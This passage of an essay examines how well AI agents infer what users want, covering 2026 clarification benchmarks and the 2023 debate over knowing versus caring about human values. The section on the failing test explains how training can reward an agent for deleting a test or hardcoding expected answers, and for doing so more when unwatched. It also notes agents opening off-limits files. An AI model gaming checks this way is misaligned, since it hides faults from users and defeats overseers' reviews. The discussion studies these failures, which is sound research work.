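The researchers had told these agents to treat the request as evidence of what the owner needed. When the agents were told instead to treat it as the complete specification, they met even fewer requirements on the first attempt, by 16 to 34 percentage points. Telling a model to look past the literal words therefore helps, but a wide gap remains between what the owner needs and what the agent delivers, and having the agent write a plan first didn't close it.

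Liu and colleagues then examined 100 failures, some of them by much weaker models. In 21, the agent ran a check that printed the problem but never changed the code in response. In 25, it followed a rule it had made up instead of one that the project documented. In another 11, it fixed the particular case the owner had complained about but not the general fault. In much of this, the agents had the information available but didn't act on it, like the models that correctly answered that Mary was unaware of the mouldy crisps and still predicted that she would report them.

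It is less clear how much this has to do with modelling minds. The shop's owner has no thoughts about duplicate charges, so she has no hidden intention for the agent to recover. The agent has to work out what she would want if she had read her own records. That takes some understanding of shopkeepers and a lot of careful reading of log files, so an agent that understood people perfectly could still fail by not opening the right file.

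*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) separates the kinds of information a request can leave out. It contains seven versions of each of 48 tasks. One version is complete, and in the others the goal, the context or the constraints are either ambiguous or missing. Five models, each in four software set-ups, produced 20,160 runs. When the goal was unclear, the share of runs that finished the task fell by 57 percentage points. When the constraints were unclear, agents finished the task almost as often as before, but the share of runs that respected the constraints fell by 73 points.

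That second figure overstates how badly the agents read people. In some versions the user never mentions that certain files are off limits, but opening them still counts as a breach, even though a new employee might open them too. Still, the finding describes a failure that is easy to miss, because the work comes back finished and looks fine.

### Asking instead of guessing

A listener who isn't sure what someone means can ask, which a novelist never needs to do with a character. Language models have often failed to ask. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) gave ten models 1,000 questions from a standard collection, more than half of them ambiguous. One was "Who played Annie?", which has a different answer for the films of 1982, 1999 and 2014. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models spotted the ambiguous ones 60 to 80% of the time. When given only the question,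 they nearly always answered it, and even the models that asked for clarification most often did so for only about 5% of the ambiguous questions.

Su and Cardie suggest, but didn't test, that training explains the gap, because the people who rate a model's replies prefer getting an answer to being asked a question. The gap may be narrower than it looks, since many of the models also labelled clear questions ambiguous, and a model that labels every question ambiguous will catch all the ambiguous ones. All ten models are out of date, so the figures don't show how often current assistants ask for clarification.

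Some gaps are also harder to notice than others. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) distinguishes an ambiguous request, whose wording has two readings, from an underspecified one, which is clear but lacks a fact needed to carry it out. Nothing in the wording of an underspecified request shows that the fact is missing, so a model can fill the gap with an assumption without anyone noticing. This may be why Huang and colleagues estimate that answering the questions their agents asked would rescue much of the unfinished work but prevent few of the broken constraints. An agent that doesn't suspect a rule exists has no reason to ask about it. Such requests are not rare. In *Who is the richest club in the championship?*, Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle (2026) classified between 16% and just over half of the questions in several widely used test sets as underspecified.

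When agents do ask, it helps a great deal. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has 100 tasks based on real commissions, worth at least $4,000 each, from the freelance site Upwork. An agent first questions a simulated client for as long as it chooses. Then one copy of the agent writes the software while another, starting from the same conversation, answers questions about what the client wants. GPT-6 Astra did best, scoring 87.5% for understanding the requirements, and 67% of its projects passed every check. Claude Opus 5 scored 84% and 63%.

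For two other models, the researchers varied how much the agent could find out. GPT-5.6 Luna completed 6% of the projects without talking to the client, 49% after asking questions and 75% when it had the full requirements from the start. GLM-5.3 Flash went from 5% to 39% to 71%. Asking questions therefore closed more than half of the gap for both models, but the conditions favoured asking. The agents were told to clarify the important details, and the client knew every requirement and gave answers that another model had checked. Real clients sometimes contradict themselves or can't say what they want until they see it.

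*SWE-Clar* scores understanding separately, and it found that for 6 to 8% of all the requirements, depending on the model, one copy correctly explained what the client wanted but the other wrote code that failed to do it. *ICAE-Bench* (2026) similarly found that GPT-5.5 got more of the user's constraints out of the conversation than Claude Opus 4.8 did, but scored a point lower overall. In most such cases, the agent probably knew what to build but lacked the skill to build it.

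Models seem able to learn to ask good questions. *Asking What Matters* (2026) studied reports of software faults and found that a useful question must concern something that affects the repair and that the user can answer. Users can describe what they saw on the screen, but not what the program was doing internally. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) trained models on simulated conversations about requests such as a picture of a family having breakfast, and rewarded them for how much their questions improved the outcome. The models learned to ask better questions, and the improvement carried over to human users. If changing the rewards is enough to produce this, models' earlier failure to ask was at least partly habit.

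### "Make the failing test pass"

Understanding what somebody wants is different from doing it. Programmers write short programs, called tests, to check whether their main code works. Suppose 95% of users who tell a coding agent to "make the failing test pass" want it to repair the code, and 5% want it to remove the test, perhaps because the test is out of date.

An agent that removes the test may have misjudged the odds and believed that this user wanted the test gone. In that case it was trying to help and made an error of inference. Or it may have correctly judged that there was a 95% chance the user wanted a repair, but made an error of aim by removing the test anyway because its training had rewarded it for finishing with no failing tests.

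Simple arithmetic shows how training can produce the second error. Suppose an attempted repair works 70% of the time, and training gives one point whenever no test fails at the end, regardless of what users want. Attempting a repair scores 0.7 points on average, and removing the test scores 1. If a checker catches a share *d* of the removals and gives them nothing, removing the test scores 1 − *d* on average, so attempting a repair scores higher only if the checker catches more than 30% of removals. The incentive to remove the test is greatest on hard problems, where users most need help. If repairs work only 20% of the time, the checker has to catch more than 80% of removals.

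This training doesn't necessarily damage the model's knowledge of what users want. If asked, it may explain clearly that deleting a test hides the fault.

An agent that served the user would attempt the repair, which gives the user what they want 0.95 × 0.7 ≈ 67% of the time, compared with 5% for removal. It usually wouldn't ask first. If a wrong guess wastes twenty minutes of the user's time, a 5% risk of guessing wrong means losing one minute on average, and answering a question may well take longer. If the user were equally likely to want either, the average loss would be ten minutes, and asking would be worthwhile.

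The deleted test looks the same whichever error the agent made, so telling them apart means changing something and watching what happens.

| Change | After an error of inference | After an error of aim |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the agent what the user probably wanted | It answers that the user wanted the test removed | It answers that the user wanted a repair, if it is honest |
| Tell it that users nearly always want a repair | It attempts the repair | It may remove the test anyway |
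| Vary whether anybody will check its work | This makes no difference | It may remove the test more often when nobody will |

None of these is decisive. An agent with the wrong aim might have learned to give false reasons for what it does, or might remove tests out of habit, whether or not anyone is checking. An agent might also have the relevant knowledge but not use it, as with the crisps. A reminder usually fixes that, so this case would look like an error of inference in the second row and an error of aim in the first.

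In the runs that Huang and colleagues report, some agents opened files that the user would have wanted left alone. The record of an agent's actions doesn't show whether it failed to realise that the user would mind, or realised it and carried on because opening the file got the task finished. It is similarly hard to tell why villains in AI fiction are feeble.

### Whether knowing what people value is progress

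A long dispute in 2023 centred on the difference between knowing what people want and aiming to achieve it. It began with Matthew Barnett's essay *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, about the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded to study the risks of advanced AI. Yudkowsky had long argued that human wishes are more complicated than they sound. In his best-known illustration, somebody asks a genie to get their mother out of a burning building, and the genie does so in a way that kills her, because the wish left out nearly everything that mattered to the person making it.

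Barnett argued that GPT-4 had made part of this problem look easier than MIRI expected. The first part is to specify what people value, in a form that can be used to rate any outcome, and the second is to get a powerful AI to pursue it. He read MIRI as having presented both parts as hard, and cited a 2017 talk in which Nate Soares, also of MIRI, used the example of the enchanted broom in *Fantasia*. The broom floods the room because its instruction to fill a cauldron leaves out everything else its master cares about. GPT-4, by contrast, could usually tell good outcomes from bad ones about as well as an ordinary person, and would give its judgement when asked. Barnett counted that as progress on the first part.

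His point depended on anyone being able to ask GPT-4 a question about human values and use the answer. A system that merely understands people could lie about what it knows or keep quiet. He was careful not to claim that MIRI had expected AI to be unable to understand human values, or that GPT-4 cared about them.

Yudkowsky answered that the hard part was getting a particular set of preferences into an AI, not getting the AI to understand people. He had always expected a sufficiently intelligent AI to predict people well, including what they would approve of. The complexity of human wishes mattered because it made the right preferences harder to instill. He said better prediction would help only as much as smoother ball bearings would help someone build a perpetual motion machine. Barnett replied that he hadn't made the claim Yudkowsky was rebutting.

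They were partly arguing about who had said what years earlier. The remaining disagreement is about whether an openly available judge of human values makes it easier to give an AI the right aims. One participant made the optimistic case with a very short piece of code that tells a system to ask GPT what is good. Another objected that "phone a stranger and ask what is good" is just as short, and nobody thinks that solves anything. A third said the comparison was unfair, because a stranger is slow and knows nothing about the situation, while a language model could be built into the system and use all of the system's information.

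The failing test suggests Barnett has a practical point. A second model that can infer what users want can read the agent's changes during training and withhold reward for a deleted test, which raises *d*. Without a model that understands the request, a person would have to read every change. So understanding can help shape a model's aims, but it doesn't guarantee the right ones.

But the judge has to be hard to fool. An agent that can't get away with deleting the test might write code that recognises the test and returns the expected answer, leaving the fault in place for everyone else. Another participant raised a deeper difficulty, which is that the more a model knows about the world, the easier it is to point it at any goal, including the wrong ones as well as human values. The outcome depends on whether training reaches the right goal more easily than its rivals, and greater knowledge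 doesn't obviously change that.

Barnett and Yudkowsky were talking about values that most people share, such as wanting one's mother out of the fire alive. Models can plainly state those values. The coding tests require them to work out something narrower, what one shop owner needs this week, and the models of 2026 often fail to. Inferring what a person wants is therefore also still an unsolved problem in everyday use of AI.

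### The alien actress

The same argument appears in *Alignment Implications of LLM Successes*, a dialogue that Zack Davis published in October 2023 between the hopeful Simplicia and the despairing Doomimir. Simplicia shows Doomimir that GPT-4, playing an obedient assistant, agrees to let its user shut it down. Doomimir is unimpressed and says, "The genie knows, but doesn't care." A model can produce the words of an obedient assistant as easily as those of a cat, and in his view neither shows what the model is aiming at.

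Simplicia answers that the performance gets practical results. Researchers had used a language model to turn "I spilled something; can you help?" into steps for a robot, such as finding and bringing a sponge. The model inferred what the person wanted from a vague complaint by following patterns in how people reason, so she expects its helpfulness and its competence to come from the same source.

Doomimir then asks her to imagine that somebody has captured an intelligent alien and forced it to act in a play. The alien learns its lines perfectly. If the director wonders whether his actress is planning to rebel after the show, a stagehand can't reassure him by saying, "But the script says her character is obedient!"

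She replies that the alien had its own goals before it was captured, and learned its lines to avoid punishment. A neural network starts with no such history, and training shapes whatever goals it ends up with. She points to a small network trained on 80% of the possible addition problems in a kind of clock arithmetic. Countless other rules would have fitted those examples and failed on the rest, but the network learned a method of addition that also works on problems left out of its training.

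Doomimir answers with the example of evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left descendants, but it produced people who like sugar and sex and who later invented sweeteners and contraception. Simplicia says that people still do much of what their ancestors did, such as eating, making friends and telling stories, and that developers, unlike evolution, can choose what to train on. Doomimir replies that this looks like success only to somebody who already shares human tastes.

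Each of them is partly right about the failing test. As Simplicia expects, training did teach the agent to aim for something, and what it learned may generalise very reliably. But it learned to aim for having no failing tests, which is so close to what users want that nobody notices the difference until a bug is hard to fix. This kind of error doesn't require an alien behind the mask. One commenter on the dialogue made the related criticism that nothing suggests GPT-4 contains a hidden agent with its own plans, and that its intelligence seems to go straight into predicting text. Like the comparison of models to physics, this criticism fits text predictors better than models that developers have rewarded for completing tasks.

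Another commenter objected to Simplicia's first example because a user who types "I need to shut you down, is that OK?" hasn't tried to shut anything down, so the reply shows only what the model writes about such a situation. Someone else proposed giving the model a command that it believes will shut it down, telling it to shut itself down, and seeing whether it uses the command. The same caution applies to anything a model says about what users want. Its account of the failing test is evidence of what it infers the user wants, but evidence of what it is trying to do comes from how it treats the test file.

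In a sequel from February 2024, *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players*, Simplicia goes further and says that nobody need care what the actress is really like as long as she stays in character. Doomimir asks whether Simplicia has considered any inner workings beyond a tendency to behave as observed. His question is the right one to ask about an agent that removes a test only when nobody is checking, because its behaviour under supervision would look perfect.

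Fiction may affect what a model aims at as well as what it knows. *Story Imprinting* (2026) trained assistants on stories about a person who helps others with tasks such as spreadsheets or emotional support. The helper's posture, breathing and pace suggested whether they liked or disliked the work, and the researchers discarded any story that stated the preference outright. The assistants took on the preferences of the characters they resembled. The same happened with stories about Latin and botany.

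To absorb a dislike of spreadsheets from a character's sigh, a model has to connect the sigh with the dislike, and so make a small inference about what the character feels. It then behaves as though the dislike were partly its own. Because stories can supply both knowledge and preferences, the two are less separate in training than in Yudkowsky's argument. That offers some hope to people who want to teach models good aims by example, but it doesn't make the teaching reliable, because the assistants took on dislikes that nobody would choose to give a helper.
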